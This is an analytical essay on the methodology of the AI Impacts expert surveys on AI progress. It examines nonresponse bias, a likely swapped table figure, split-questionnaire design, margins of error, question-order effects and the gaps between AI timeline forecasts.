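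AI Impacts concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. They are often enthusiastic about the survey, and a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But there can't be many of them among the respondents, since they would presumably belong to the 10.3% who said they had thought "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines. Enthusiasts alone can't account for the majority who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if that majority included the entire 10.3%, removing them would leave 53% of the remaining respondents at 5% or more.

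### Comparing the people who answered with those who did not

Surveyors can't learn the opinions of people who don't respond, but they can look up public information about some of them. Grace and colleagues did this for random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, estimating their gender, region, citation counts, the year they began their doctorate and whether they worked in industry or at a university.

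People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps are sizeable, but they bias the result only if the groups also think differently. Suppose that industry researchers made up 25% of non-respondents and 15% of respondents, and that 50% of industry researchers were worried, compared with 60% of academics. The survey would then show 58.5% of respondents worried, and restoring industry to its proper weight would lower this to about 57.7%. In the actual survey, industry and academic respondents both gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%.

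Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the direct extinction questions, against 5% for those who took theirs in North America and Europe. If those with Asian degrees were less likely to answer, as AI Impacts believes, a more complete survey would have reported somewhat more concern, the opposite of what the critic feared. The published comparison covers people in Asia, who are not quite the same group as people who studied there. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but only about one in ten of those invited were women, so correcting for the women who did not answer would change little.

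Seniority deserves more attention. Grace and colleagues conclude that it had little effect, which is true when seniority is measured by citations. Of respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, as did 56.3% of those with at least 10,000. But among respondents who had worked in their field for twenty years or more, the share was 48.0%, 10 points below the overall figure, making them the only group in the comparison without a majority. This group may be small, in which case chance could explain some of the gap.

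Comparing respondents with non-respondents on traits such as age, country and citations rules out large distortions from a lopsided mix of careers and regions, but it can't detect people who stayed away because of what they think. Two researchers who match on all these traits can disagree completely about extinction, and a search of their web pages won't show which of them is more likely to open the email.

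### Prior thought, and a table with a probable error

How much thought respondents said they had given the subject is slightly closer to a measure of opinion. AI Impacts looked separately at those who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate for an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely considered a question are unlikely to join a survey because they feel strongly about it, so this is good evidence that the 5% median isn't due to people who were already very worried. It is weaker evidence about the 85% who didn't respond, since respondents with little interest in the subject may still differ from nonrespondents with little interest.

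A table in the 2023 paper appears to show that 34% of the 621 people who had thought little about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10%, compared with 71% of the 1,113 who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it. If those figures were right, overrepresenting the second group among the respondents would have badly inflated the results.

The 71% can't be right, however, if the paper's other figures are. Another table gives a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes among people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The totals don't add up either. Overall, 38% of the 2,704 answers, or about 1,028, were at least 10%. The 71% and the 34% would already account for about 1,001 of these, leaving 27 for the roughly 970 people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought, or 3% of them. Those people would have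 to be far less worried than people who had given it either a little thought or a lot.

The most likely explanation is that two numbers were swapped. Among people who had thought a lot, the table shows 41% giving extremely good outcomes more than a 10% chance and 71% giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. If these figures are swapped, the share giving a bad outcome more than 10% is 34% among those who had thought little, about 37% among those in between, and 41% among those who had thought a lot, which is the order one would expect. The swap would also fit the other table's median of 15% for extremely good outcomes among those who had thought a lot, and AI Impacts' later description of this group's risk estimates as "similar and somewhat higher".

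This is still an inference from the published totals, but the raw answers, which are public, could settle it. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code, written by Tom Adamczewski, for analysing them. The 71% is too uncertain to quote until someone has confirmed it.

The correction affects how much nonresponse could have biased the survey. With the swapped figures, leaving out all 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject lowers the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance from 38% to about 36%. With the printed figures, the share would fall to 15%. If the swap is right, the survey could have attracted far too many such people without changing its main result very much.

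### Logos and refusals

In 2022 AI Impacts varied the affiliations and logos on its survey invitations. Some carried the name of Oxford University or its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival. Others named AI Impacts or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about AI, and some had no affiliation. The logos made no systematic difference to the response rate. The rate was especially high for invitations with Oxford alone and especially low for those with Oxford and its institute, which AI Impacts attributes to chance.

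AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment. It sent small batches one after another, changed other parts of the invitation as it went, and favoured the versions that seemed promising. A logo associated with warnings about AI could also attract some worried people and put off an equal number of unworried ones, leaving the response rate the same but the answers quite different. To test for that, a surveyor would have to compare the answers under each logo.

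The survey's history offers a better argument. AI Impacts says it was extremely obscure in 2016, when the median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was already 5%. If people who recognised the organisers were driving the result, the median should have risen as the organisers became better known, but it did not.

In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only twelve people out of tens of thousands invited seem to have used it. Two of them said they had declined partly to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as building support for slowing AI down or drawing attention to distant risks at the expense of present problems. AI Impacts thinks such refusals might account for something like 10% of non-respondents, but doubts the share is that high.

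If 10% of non-respondents refused for these reasons and would all have given less than 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then the share of everyone invited who would give 5% or more falls from 57.8% to 53%. If two in twelve refused, it falls to just under 50%. Twelve volunteers can't establish either refusal rate, but the example shows that a fairly small boycott could bring the share below a majority with nearly half the field still worried.

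This evidence makes the extremes of the 9% to 94% range very unlikely. A response rate twice as high among worried people would be hard to explain when the invitation didn't reveal the subject and prior interest made so little difference to the answers. Allowing for errors in the other direction too, a true share between 40% and 65% seems a fair reading of the 57.8%, though this is a judgement and the published checks don't prove it. On this reading, the median for extremely bad outcomes is probably 5% or a little below.

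### Paying a smaller sample more

One proposal is to invite fewer people and spend more on each. Suppose a surveyor invites 4,000 randomly chosen researchers, offers each $100 to respond, and gets answers from 40%. The payments would total $160,000, not much more than the maximum possible cost of the 2023 rewards. With 1,600 answers instead of 2,704, the standard error for a share near 58% would rise only from 0.9 to 1.2 points, while the proportion of invited researchers whose answers are unknown would fall from 85% to 60%. Because nonresponse is by far the larger source of doubt, the small loss of precision would be well worth accepting.

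Larger payments may not raise the response rate. One of the surveyors has said that they had already tried offering $100 and that, if anything, it lowered the rate. That may have been chance, but a large sum from a stranger may also look like fraud, or may not interest well-paid people who are short of time. AI Impacts still lists paying some respondents much more than $50, and estimating the effect, among the further steps it could take to address nonresponse.

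The extra money might do most good if it went only to people who had ignored every reminder. A surveyor could pick 500 of them at random, approach them personally and offer $300 each. If 200 answered, the payments would cost $60,000 and the standard error of their share would be about 3.5 points. A result near 58% would make it much more likely that the majority is real, while a result near 35% would be strong evidence against it. The views of the 300 who still refused would remain unknown, but the surveyors would have some answers from a group whose views they have had to guess.

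## Dividing the questions among respondents

The 2023 survey took about 16 minutes, which is too short for each respondent to answer every question. Grace and colleagues wanted forecasts for 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Each forecast requires three numbers, such as the years until the task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Even at half a minute per task, these forecasts alone would take almost 20 minutes. They also wanted dates for HLMI and full automation, ratings of eleven worrying scenarios, predictions about AI systems in 2043 and several kinds of opinion about risk.

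The surveyors had good reason not to send everyone an hour-long questionnaire. *Reduction of Survey Length through Split Questionnaire Design* points to evidence that longer surveys discourage people from taking part and lead those who do to answer less well, and 85% of the people the surveyors could reach were already not answering.

Each respondent received a randomly chosen part of the questionnaire. According to AI Impacts, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. The people who see a question are a random sample of all respondents, so their answers estimate what everyone would have said. If 58% of all 2,778 respondents would have given a certain answer, a random 650 of them will usually show a figure within 4 points of 58%. Because a computer assigns the questions at random, people's opinions don't affect which questions they are given, though they may affect which ones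 people skip.

### Split questionnaires and matrix sampling

Statisticians call this a split questionnaire design. *Split Questionnaire Designs* (Chipperfield, Barr and Steel, 2018) defines it as a sample design that lets surveyors collect different sets of items from different people. In the simplest case the uncollected answers are "missing completely at random", meaning that the chance of a gap is unrelated to the respondent or to what the answer would have been. Under the weaker condition "missing at random", that chance may depend on something the surveyor has recorded, such as the respondent's region, and the analyst can adjust for it.

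In *Split Questionnaire Design Literature Review*, Cooney, Creel and colleagues (2020) trace the idea of dividing a questionnaire among respondents to work by Good in 1969 and 1970. They also mention Herzog and Bachman's 1981 advice to split long questionnaires into parts and give the parts in different orders. They find that the idea attracted little attention until Raghunathan and Grizzle published a paper on it in 1995.

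An older name, matrix sampling, comes from picturing the answers as a grid with a row for each person and a column for each question. The surveyor fills in only some of the cells, for instance by drawing a few questions from a pool for each person, as ESPAI does with its 39 tasks. *A Split Questionnaire Survey Design applied to German* (2016) explains that Raghunathan and Grizzle instead divided the questionnaire into several components and gave each person some of them. They then filled the gaps by multiple imputation, in which a statistical model uses the answers a person gave to predict each missing one several times, with some randomness. The spread among the predictions shows how uncertain they are.

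Imputation works only if enough people have answered both the missing question and the questions used to predict it. The three-form design, which *Three-Form Split Questionnaire Design for Panel Surveys* (2020) considers as a remedy for dropout, ensures this overlap. Usually, everyone answers a core set of questions, the remaining questions are split into three modules, and each person gets two of the three. With 2,700 respondents, 1,800 would answer each module, and 900 would answer any given pair of questions from different modules. The drawback is that each person still answers two thirds of the questions outside the core, whereas each ESPAI respondent answered only a tenth of the tasks.

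GESIS's *Split Questionnaire Designs as a clever way to make surveys shorter* points out that how surveyors build the modules also affects data quality. Keeping each topic in one module makes the questionnaire read naturally, but someone who misses that module gives no answers on the topic, which leaves a model little data for estimating the missing answers. In simulations with data from a German online panel, modules that mixed topics at random worked better. Grace and colleagues avoid the problem by analysing only the answers each question received.

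### Saving time and testing wording

Surveyors also run split-ballot experiments, in which different groups of respondents see different wordings of a question. *Design, Evaluation, and Analysis of Questionnaires for Survey Research* notes that a survey that skips some questions for each respondent to save time looks very similar. Both designs leave the same kind of gaps in the data but require different analyses.

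When one group is asked when AI will be able to do laundry and another when it will be able to write songs, there is no reason to compare or average their answers. Surveys also give two groups different wordings of the same question in order to compare the answers. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half the people who got this question saw four examples of such research, and the other half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI models. The answers barely differed. A gap at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time, so the surveyors pooled all 1,329 answers.

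Pooling answers is harder to justify when the wordings produce different results, as the two ways of asking about dates do. Grace and colleagues gave the two sets of answers equal weight because they didn't know which was more accurate. That is reasonable, but the resulting date depends partly on the 50:50 split.

Grace and colleagues divided respondents unequally among the three direct extinction questions. About half got the general version (1,321 answers), a quarter got one about humans failing to control AI (661), and a quarter got one limited to the next 100 years (655). They say they based the sizes of such groups on factors like a question's importance and the value of a larger sample.

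This split was efficient. It gave the general question a margin of error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.3 if respondents had been divided into three equal groups of 879. The standard error of the difference between the general version and either narrower one is 2.4 points under both splits. Only the comparison between the two narrower versions is less precise, with a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 2.4.

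### One respondent's route

Suppose Ana, who published a paper at ICML in 2022, opens the 2023 survey. The software assigns her one of the two date framings with equal probability. She gets the fixed-probabilities framing and keeps it for every question about dates, since switching framings might confuse her.

A respondent might get these four of the 39 tasks: folding laundry, writing a Top 40 song, replicating a machine-learning study and beating the best Starcraft players. She gives three numbers for each. There are 82,251 possible sets of four tasks, about thirty times the number of respondents, so probably nobody else gets the same set.

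Some respondents give dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while others answer questions about full automation of labour (FAOL). The FAOL group first gives dates for the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated and give a date for it, before giving a date for FAOL itself. The HLMI question has 1,714 usable answers and the FAOL question has 774.

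The published totals support the account that each respondent was asked about either HLMI or FAOL, not both. Grace and colleagues checked 17,793 questions about dates from 2,752 people, or about 6.5 per person. A respondent given four tasks and HLMI has five such questions, while one given four tasks and the FAOL sequence has ten. An average of 6.5 fits a split of about 70% HLMI and 30% FAOL. If everyone had received both, the average would have been close to 11.

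In the AI Impacts survey, everyone gets the five-way question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 2,704 people answered it. About half of the respondents rate the eleven scenarios, such as AI spreading false information. Smaller groups answer other questions. Between 649 and 667 people judged each of eleven traits that AI systems might have in 2043, and 912 said whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

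*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes each participant as getting one of three questions about an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of progress driven by AI that improves AI. But those questions have about 299, 298 and 282 answers, a total of 879, so only about a third of respondents can have received one.

Near the end, Ana gets one of the three direct extinction questions, the one limited to 100 years, and then questions about her background.

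AI Impacts says that the draws at different stages are independent, apart from the date framing and some open-ended follow-up questions. Ana's assignment to HLMI therefore did not affect which extinction question she got. If it had, a difference in answers between groups given different extinction questions might have come from what each group had read earlier. The preprint includes a diagram showing the branches and the percentage of respondents sent down each, though Grace and colleagues note that it omits some of the random draws within them.

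In the 2022 round, people who had taken the 2016 ESPAI or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues got their old questions again, plus some extra ones, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). This let the surveyors compare the same people's answers over time. Reusing the old questions shouldn't favour any opinion where they were also assigned at random, but an analyst would be wrong to assume that everyone's questions were newly drawn.

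### The cost in precision

When a share is near 50%, its 95% margin of error in percentage points is roughly 100 divided by the square root of the number of answers. The table gives more exact values, which are for 2023 unless otherwise noted.

| Question | Answers | Margin for a share near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run effects of HLMI | 2,704 | 1.9 points |
| Date of HLMI | 1,714 | 2.4 points |
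| Eleven scenarios | 1,345 | 2.7 points |
| Extinction-level outcome, general | 1,321 | 2.7 points |
| Date of FAOL | 774 | 3.5 points |
| Extinction-level outcome within 100 years | 655 | 3.8 points |
| Whether the intelligence-explosion argument is right | 299 | 5.7 points |
| Any one of the 39 tasks | about 250 | 6.2 points |
| Extinction-level outcome, general, in 2022 | 149 | 8.0 points |

A median also has a margin of error, measured in rank. With 149 answers, the middle person in the sample could plausibly fall anywhere from the 42nd to the 58th percentile of all respondents. A different sample would hardly change the median if most people in that range gave the same round number, but could change it a lot if their answers ranged from 2% to 15%.

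Estimates for the task questions lose the most precision when questions are divided among respondents. Grace and colleagues compared 2022 with 2023 among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing, and found that the 50% date for HLMI had moved about 12 years earlier, with a 95% interval from 8 to 17 years. For proving publishable mathematical theorems they found almost no change, but the interval ran from about seven years later to seven years earlier. That result doesn't show that opinion about theorems was unchanged, because a shift of five years in either direction would also fit it.

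Only seven of the 32 tasks compared showed a change that would arise by chance less than one time in twenty, and all seven moved earlier. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two such changes in 32 comparisons, so at least one of the shifts is probably real, but a headline about any single task would be unwise.

This tradeoff seems acceptable for the tasks. Had the surveyors asked about only four tasks, each would have had over 2,500 answers and a margin of 2 points, but they would have learned nothing about the other 35. Precision matters more for a headline figure, which is presumably why everyone got the five-way question.

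### Answers that no one can link

*A Split Questionnaire Survey Design applied to German* warns that splitting can leave very small samples for analyses that use several questions at once. ESPAI's tasks are an extreme case. The chance that a respondent gets two particular tasks is

(4 × 3) / (39 × 38) = 0.8%

If the software draws tasks evenly, about 22 of the 2,752 people see any given pair of tasks. About half of those 22 answer in each of the two date framings, so an analyst must convert the answers into the same form before analyzing them together.

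A correlation can measure whether researchers who expect AI to write good scientific papers soon also expect it to wire a house soon. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. If 22 people answer both questions and the correlation is 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. Only about one person sees any given set of three tasks.

Questions with larger groups are easier to link. When two draws are independent, the number of people who get both questions is roughly

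(number who get the first × number who get the second) / number of respondents

About 660 people judged whether AI systems in 2043 would take actions to gain power, and 1,321 answered the general extinction question. A little over 300 should have answered both, enough to tell whether the two beliefs are at all strongly correlated. Answers about the scenarios are even easier to compare with each other, because each of the 1,345 people in that group rated all eleven.

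Different people gave dates for HLMI and for FAOL, so the gap of about 70 years between them is a gap between groups. Random allocation makes it very unlikely that the groups held different opinions to begin with. But the answers can't show whether an individual researcher would give 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, or would notice the conflict and change one of the dates. A surveyor could find out by asking a few hundred people both questions and having them explain any difference.

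No respondent saw more than one of the three extinction questions, so comparing the answers to them means comparing different groups of people. Asking everyone all three would measure the differences more precisely, because each person's answers could be compared with each other. But it would also encourage people to make their answers agree, so the surveyors would learn less about how each wording works by itself.

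### What respondents read first

A question can change the answers to later ones by bringing something to mind. Someone who has just rated the dangers of misinformation, inequality and biased algorithms may think of extinction as one worry among many and give it a lower probability. Or the list may make them gloomy, and they may give extinction a higher probability.

Putting questions in random order can reveal such effects but doesn't remove them. Suppose that 50% of people would give an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance if they were asked about it first, and 40% would do so after reading about everyday risks. A survey with a fixed order would produce only one of these figures. A survey with a random order would produce about 45%, which is an average over two contexts and no closer to a "true" opinion, but the surveyor could compare the two halves of the sample and discover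 the 10-point effect.

ESPAI mostly varies which questions people see and keeps the stages in order, but this still allows some useful comparisons. AI Impacts says that half the respondents were asked about everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction, in reply to critics who think the survey concentrates on extinction. Anyone can therefore use the public data to compare the five-way answers of that half with those of the other half. With about 1,350 people in each group, a difference of 4 points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance.

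That comparison would help explain why answers to the five-way question changed between 2022 and 2023 while answers to the two direct questions asked in both years hardly did. On the five-way question, the share of respondents giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The groups were large enough to rule out chance as the explanation. The mean answer to the general version of the direct question went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for the version about control went from 20.5% to 19.4%.

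Researchers may have become less worried about extremely bad outcomes in general, but then the direct answers would probably have fallen too. Question order may also have contributed. AI Impacts lists changes to the order and flow of questions among the differences between the two rounds, and the 2023 round added questions about a range of other risks. The scenarios can't easily explain the whole drop, though. If they affected only the half who read them, that half would have had to fall from 48% to about 28% to bring the total down to 38%. An effect that size would be surprising, but researchers can check for it because the answers are available.

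Everyone who reaches a direct extinction question has already answered the five-way question, and a person who gave extremely bad outcomes 5% there may well write 5% again. Grace and colleagues treat the similarity of answers across the questions as a sign that the result is robust, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Asking a random half of respondents the direct question first would show how much the earlier answer affects the later one.

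The order of questions may also affect answers about full automation. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through particular jobs might shift people's expectations about automation as a whole. They could test this by randomizing both whether each respondent is asked about HLMI or FAOL and whether the questions about jobs come first. The roughly 2,490 usable answers would make four groups of about 620. To measure the effect of asking about jobs first, an analyst would compare the two groups that got those questions first with the two that did not, which gives over 1,200 people on each side.

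A third random choice could determine whether respondents see the HLMI question's instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. This would create eight groups of about 310, but each comparison would still have more than 1,200 people on each side. The design would take no more of respondents' time than the job questions themselves, and it could show how much of the 70-year gap comes from each difference between the questions.

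### Did only a handful answer about extinction?

Dividing the questionnaire has led to a complaint that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions. AI Impacts attributes the complaint to a misreading, though it does not name anyone who has made it. It says readers see that only about a quarter of respondents answered the question about the next 100 years, but do not notice that nearly all the others answered one of two very similar questions.

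The complaint is wrong for 2023. The five-way question received 2,704 answers, from 97% of respondents. A total of 2,637 people, or 95%, answered one of the three direct questions, which received 1,321, 661 and 655 answers.

The criticism has more force for the 2022 survey. Of its 738 respondents, 149 answered the general question and 162 answered the version about control, 42% in total. AI Impacts reported medians of 5% and 10% for the two questions and said that it had asked "a subset of participants", but its page did not give the number of answers to either. A reader who saw "738 responses" at the top and "Median 10%" further down would naturally assume that the median came from all 738, so the critics had reason to object.

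Small groups of respondents would be a reason to discard the 2022 results only if they had made the results badly wrong. The 2023 round is a good check because much larger groups answered the same two questions.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General version | 149 answers, median 5%, mean 15.7% | 1,321 answers, median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Version about control | 162 answers, median 10%, mean 20.5% | 661 answers, median 10%, mean 19.4% |

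Neither median changed, and neither mean moved by much more than a point. The simpler explanation is that the 149 randomly chosen people represented the respondents well, though a change in opinion could have cancelled out an error in 2022.

In 2022 the mean answer was 4.8 points higher for the version about control, but the groups were small and the standard error was 2.7 points, so AI Impacts rightly said that the difference could be noise. The 2023 groups were larger. The difference was smaller, at 3.2 points, but the standard error was only 1.2, which made chance a poor explanation.

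The complaint also focuses on a less serious problem than nonresponse. Asking all 738 respondents the general question would have cut the margin of error from 8 points to under 4, but it would not have added answers from the roughly 3,500 other researchers AI Impacts contacted who never replied.

### From three wordings to one claim

AI Impacts draws a conclusion about all respondents from the three groups' answers. If some people give at least a 5% chance to an extinction-level outcome ever happening, others to it happening within 100 years, and others to it happening by one specific route, then the whole group must think the chance of it ever happening by any route is at least 5%.

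An event can't be more likely to happen within 100 years than to happen at all, and it can't be more likely to result from a loss of control than from any cause. So a consistent person who answers 5% to either narrower question would answer at least 5% to the general one. Because respondents were assigned to groups at random, what is true of half of a group should be true of about half of all respondents.

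The reasoning assumes that respondents are consistent, and the survey gives reason to doubt that they are. If they were, the mean for the version about control could not exceed the mean for the general version, apart from sampling error. But the mean was 19.4% for the version about control and 16.2% for the general version, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys. Some people apparently give the specific danger a higher probability than they would have given the broader one, so an answer of 5% from them on the version about control doesn't guarantee 5% on the general version. The 100-year version doesn't show this problem, since its mean of 14.4% is below the general version's, as it should be.

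The inference also leads to a false conclusion. The version about control had a median answer of 10%, so by the same logic the general question should have a median of at least 10%, but the median among the 1,321 people who answered the general question was 5%.

Still, the conclusion doesn't depend on that argument. Those 1,321 people are a random sample of the respondents, and their median supports the claim that the typical respondent puts the general risk at 5% or more. With the three versions combined, the 45th percentile is also 5%, so at least 55% of those 2,637 people gave 5% or more. Sampling error would not readily explain a share that far above half.

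At least half of each group gave 5% or more to the version it saw, so at least half of all 2,637 people did too, and this claim requires no assumption about consistency. But it combines answers to different questions, and a pooled percentage depends on how the surveyors divided people among them. With the actual allocation, about 47% of the 2,637 gave at least a 10% chance to the version they saw. If the surveyors had sent 80% of people to the 100-year version and 10% to each of the others, the pooled share would have been about 43%, with no change in anyone's opinion. AI Impacts can fairly say that thousands of researchers answered a question about extinction or something like it, but it shouldn't give 2,637 as the number who answered any one of the three versions.

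### Reporting the denominator

Each percentage from a divided survey should come with the number of people who answered that question. The total number of respondents is also useful for describing the survey, but it can't replace the count for a single result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* correctly gives both, reporting that the 2023 survey covered 2,778 researchers and that the median and mean it quotes are based on 1,321 of them.

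*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) quotes a range of 38% to 51% from a survey of 2,778 researchers. The lower figure comes from 2,704 people and the upper one from 661, but the paper gives neither number beside the range. The range runs from the lowest to the highest result across four differently worded questions, each with its own margin of error. A reader who doesn't know about the wording variants could mistake the range itself for a margin of error.

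A single question can have three different counts: the people who were shown it, those who answered, and those whose answers the analysts used. An even draw would have shown each task to about 282 people, but the analysts had around 250 usable forecasts per task. Across all the questions about dates, Grace and colleagues removed roughly 1,350 of 17,793 answers, mostly because they were incomplete or gave a later year a lower probability than an earlier one, even though the chance that an event has happened by a given year can't fall over time. A report should say which count it uses, and give the others when they differ by much.

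Writers should also explain why only some respondents answered a question. "Only 24% of respondents answered" suggests that the other 76% refused, when the software never showed them the question. A comparison between years should give the number who answered in each year, because the smaller group accounts for most of the uncertainty. A claim about how the answers to two questions are related should give the number of people who answered both, which may be far smaller than the number who answered each question.

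A full statement can take only one more line of a newspaper column than the bare percentage, as in "Of the 661 researchers randomly assigned the question about loss of control, 51% gave at least a 10% chance, with a sampling margin of about 4 points."

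## Asking when AI will reach a milestone

The surveyors calculated the 2023 survey's best-known date, 2047, from 1,714 answers, each consisting of three pairs of a year and a probability, so it need not be a year that any respondent wrote. To calculate it, they had to define the milestone, choose how to ask the question, decide which answers to exclude, and merge the rest into one curve. Some of these choices changed the date by decades, while others hardly changed it.

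### Every task or every occupation

Researchers who ask when AI will reach a milestone have to define what counts as reaching it. Grace and colleagues counted each of their 39 narrow tasks as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get it working within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. This keeps the forecast separate from guesses about demand. For example, a robot that outruns the best human runners over five kilometres of city streets could be feasible even if nobody ever builds one.

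The HLMI and FAOL questions are also about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain why it is expected later than HLMI. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, because "full automation of labour" sounds like a change in the economy.

The averaged 2023 forecasts give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a gap of ten years. The dates for a 50% chance are 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap between the 50% dates was more than sixty years in each of the first three rounds. In the 2024 round it was 56 years (2042 and 2098), and Portfolio reports that the surveyors still could not explain it.

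The order of the two forecasts is odd, as well as the distance between them. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so HLMI should come no earlier than FAOL. This applies even to jobs that seem to be more than the sum of their tasks. A surgeon has to combine many skills and cope with surprises, but running a whole operation is also a task, and a machine that can't do it better than a surgeon can't do every task.

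The gap is already present in respondents' raw answers, before any curve is fitted to them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates those answers, and the first table covers the fixed-probabilities framing.

| Chance of the milestone | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 70 years |
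| 90% | 50 years | 100 years |

The second covers the fixed-years framing.

| Period | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Within 40 years | 50% | (not asked) |
| Within 50 years | (not asked) | 10% |

In the first table, the typical date for an even chance of FAOL is 50 years later than the one for HLMI. In the second, the median probability of HLMI within 20 years is fifteen times that of FAOL.

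### Testing the explanations

The FAOL question doesn't include the HLMI question's no-disruption condition, so people answering it could allow for wars, pandemics or a collapse of research, which would make their dates later. The raw answers show roughly how much disruption they would have had to expect to explain the later dates.

Suppose the two questions concern the same event and the condition is the only difference between them. Let *d* be the chance of a major disruption within 20 years. The chance of FAOL by then must be at least the chance of no disruption multiplied by the chance of HLMI without one:

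P(FAOL) ≥ (1 − *d*) × P(HLMI without disruption)

In the fixed-years framing, the mean answers for 20 years were 12.3% for FAOL and 34.7% for HLMI. These answers are consistent only if researchers put *d*, the chance of a catastrophe for science by 2043, at about 65% or more (1 − 12.3/34.7). The survey did not ask them for this estimate, but 65% seems far too high, so the condition can explain only a small part of the gap.

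The questions about particular jobs look more promising, especially the one in which people named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate can't sensibly predict that FAOL will arrive before that job is automated. People answering about HLMI get no such prompt, and may imagine a generally clever machine without considering the hardest jobs.

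The jobs people named partly fit this account. Their most common choices were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), medicine (56), management (49) and the arts, sport and media (39). These jobs mostly depend on judgement and expertise, so slow progress in robotics can't be the only thing respondents had in mind. Surprisingly, the AI researchers often picked work like their own, even though they had just answered a question about AI researchers.

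Having to name a last job can't fully explain the contradiction, however. In the chart of 2023 forecasts by Grace and colleagues, the dates for replacing surgeons and AI researchers are both later than the date for HLMI. Respondents gave the dates for these two occupations before they had to name a last job or read the definition of full automation, so some of the contradiction appears as soon as the question is about one occupation. Respondents seem to demand more of a machine that replaces a surgeon than of one that "can accomplish every task", even though the second machine could also replace the surgeon.

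It would take an experiment to establish the cause of the gap, but the evidence favours some explanations over others. The no-disruption condition is too weak to explain the gap, and the statistics don't create it. The remaining explanation is that "tasks" and "occupations" bring different things to mind, and a list of particular jobs probably strengthens the effect.

A reader can't tell from that which date to believe. The FAOL date may deserve more weight because respondents had considered particular jobs first. But a respondent who had already written 30 years for one job and 60 for another may have felt obliged to write a larger number for all jobs together, whatever they thought about full automation itself.

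### Offering years or offering probabilities

The two framings should give the same result. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should write "20" when given the 50% probability and "50%" when given the 20-year period.

In practice, the two ways of asking gave answers that differed by a factor of two. The averaged curve for the 875 people given fixed probabilities reached 50% in 17 years, or 2040. For the 837 people given fixed years, it took 34 years, until 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the difference is not specific to one sample.

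Adamczewski shows the same effect in forecasts of when machines will be able to do a retail salesperson's job. Of the respondents asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier. When the survey instead asked for the chance that machines could do the job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. If the framing made no difference, about 85% of these answers would also have been at least 50%, and the median would have been well above 50%.

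Grace and colleagues report this effect without explaining it. One possibility is that respondents take a list of 10, 20 and 40 years as a hint about when the surveyors expect the event. Another is that they tend to write a low, a middling and a high number, whatever the years are. The median answers for HLMI, 10%, 30% and 50%, loosely fit this second explanation.

But the pull can't be very strong. People asked how likely FAOL was within 10, 20 and 50 years gave median answers of 0%, 2% and 10%, so they were willing to put low probabilities on all three periods.

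Fixed probabilities may also lead people to give early dates. A person who thinks HLMI has only a 30% chance of ever arriving can easily express that in the fixed-years framing by writing 5%, 10% and 15%. In the fixed-probabilities framing, that person's probability never reaches 50% or 90%, so they have to write "never" twice. Some may write a large but ordinary number instead because a number seems to be expected. People may also start with a small number of years for the 10% chance and not increase it enough for the 90% chance.

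A surveyor could easily measure how much the offered years influence people's answers. One random group would be asked about 5, 10 and 20 years, and another about 20, 50 and 100. Both would give a probability for 20 years, and the two groups' answers would be about the same if the lists had no influence.

Such a test would show which lists change people's answers, but not which answers are right. Nobody knows whether 2040 or 2057 is the better forecast. The narrow tasks may allow an earlier check, because the averaged forecasts in 2023 gave 33 of the 39 at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. Once enough of those dates have passed, someone can compare which group gave higher probabilities to the tasks AI had achieved by then and lower probabilities to the rest. Even then, a framing that produces accurate forecasts for laundry folding might not do so for HLMI.

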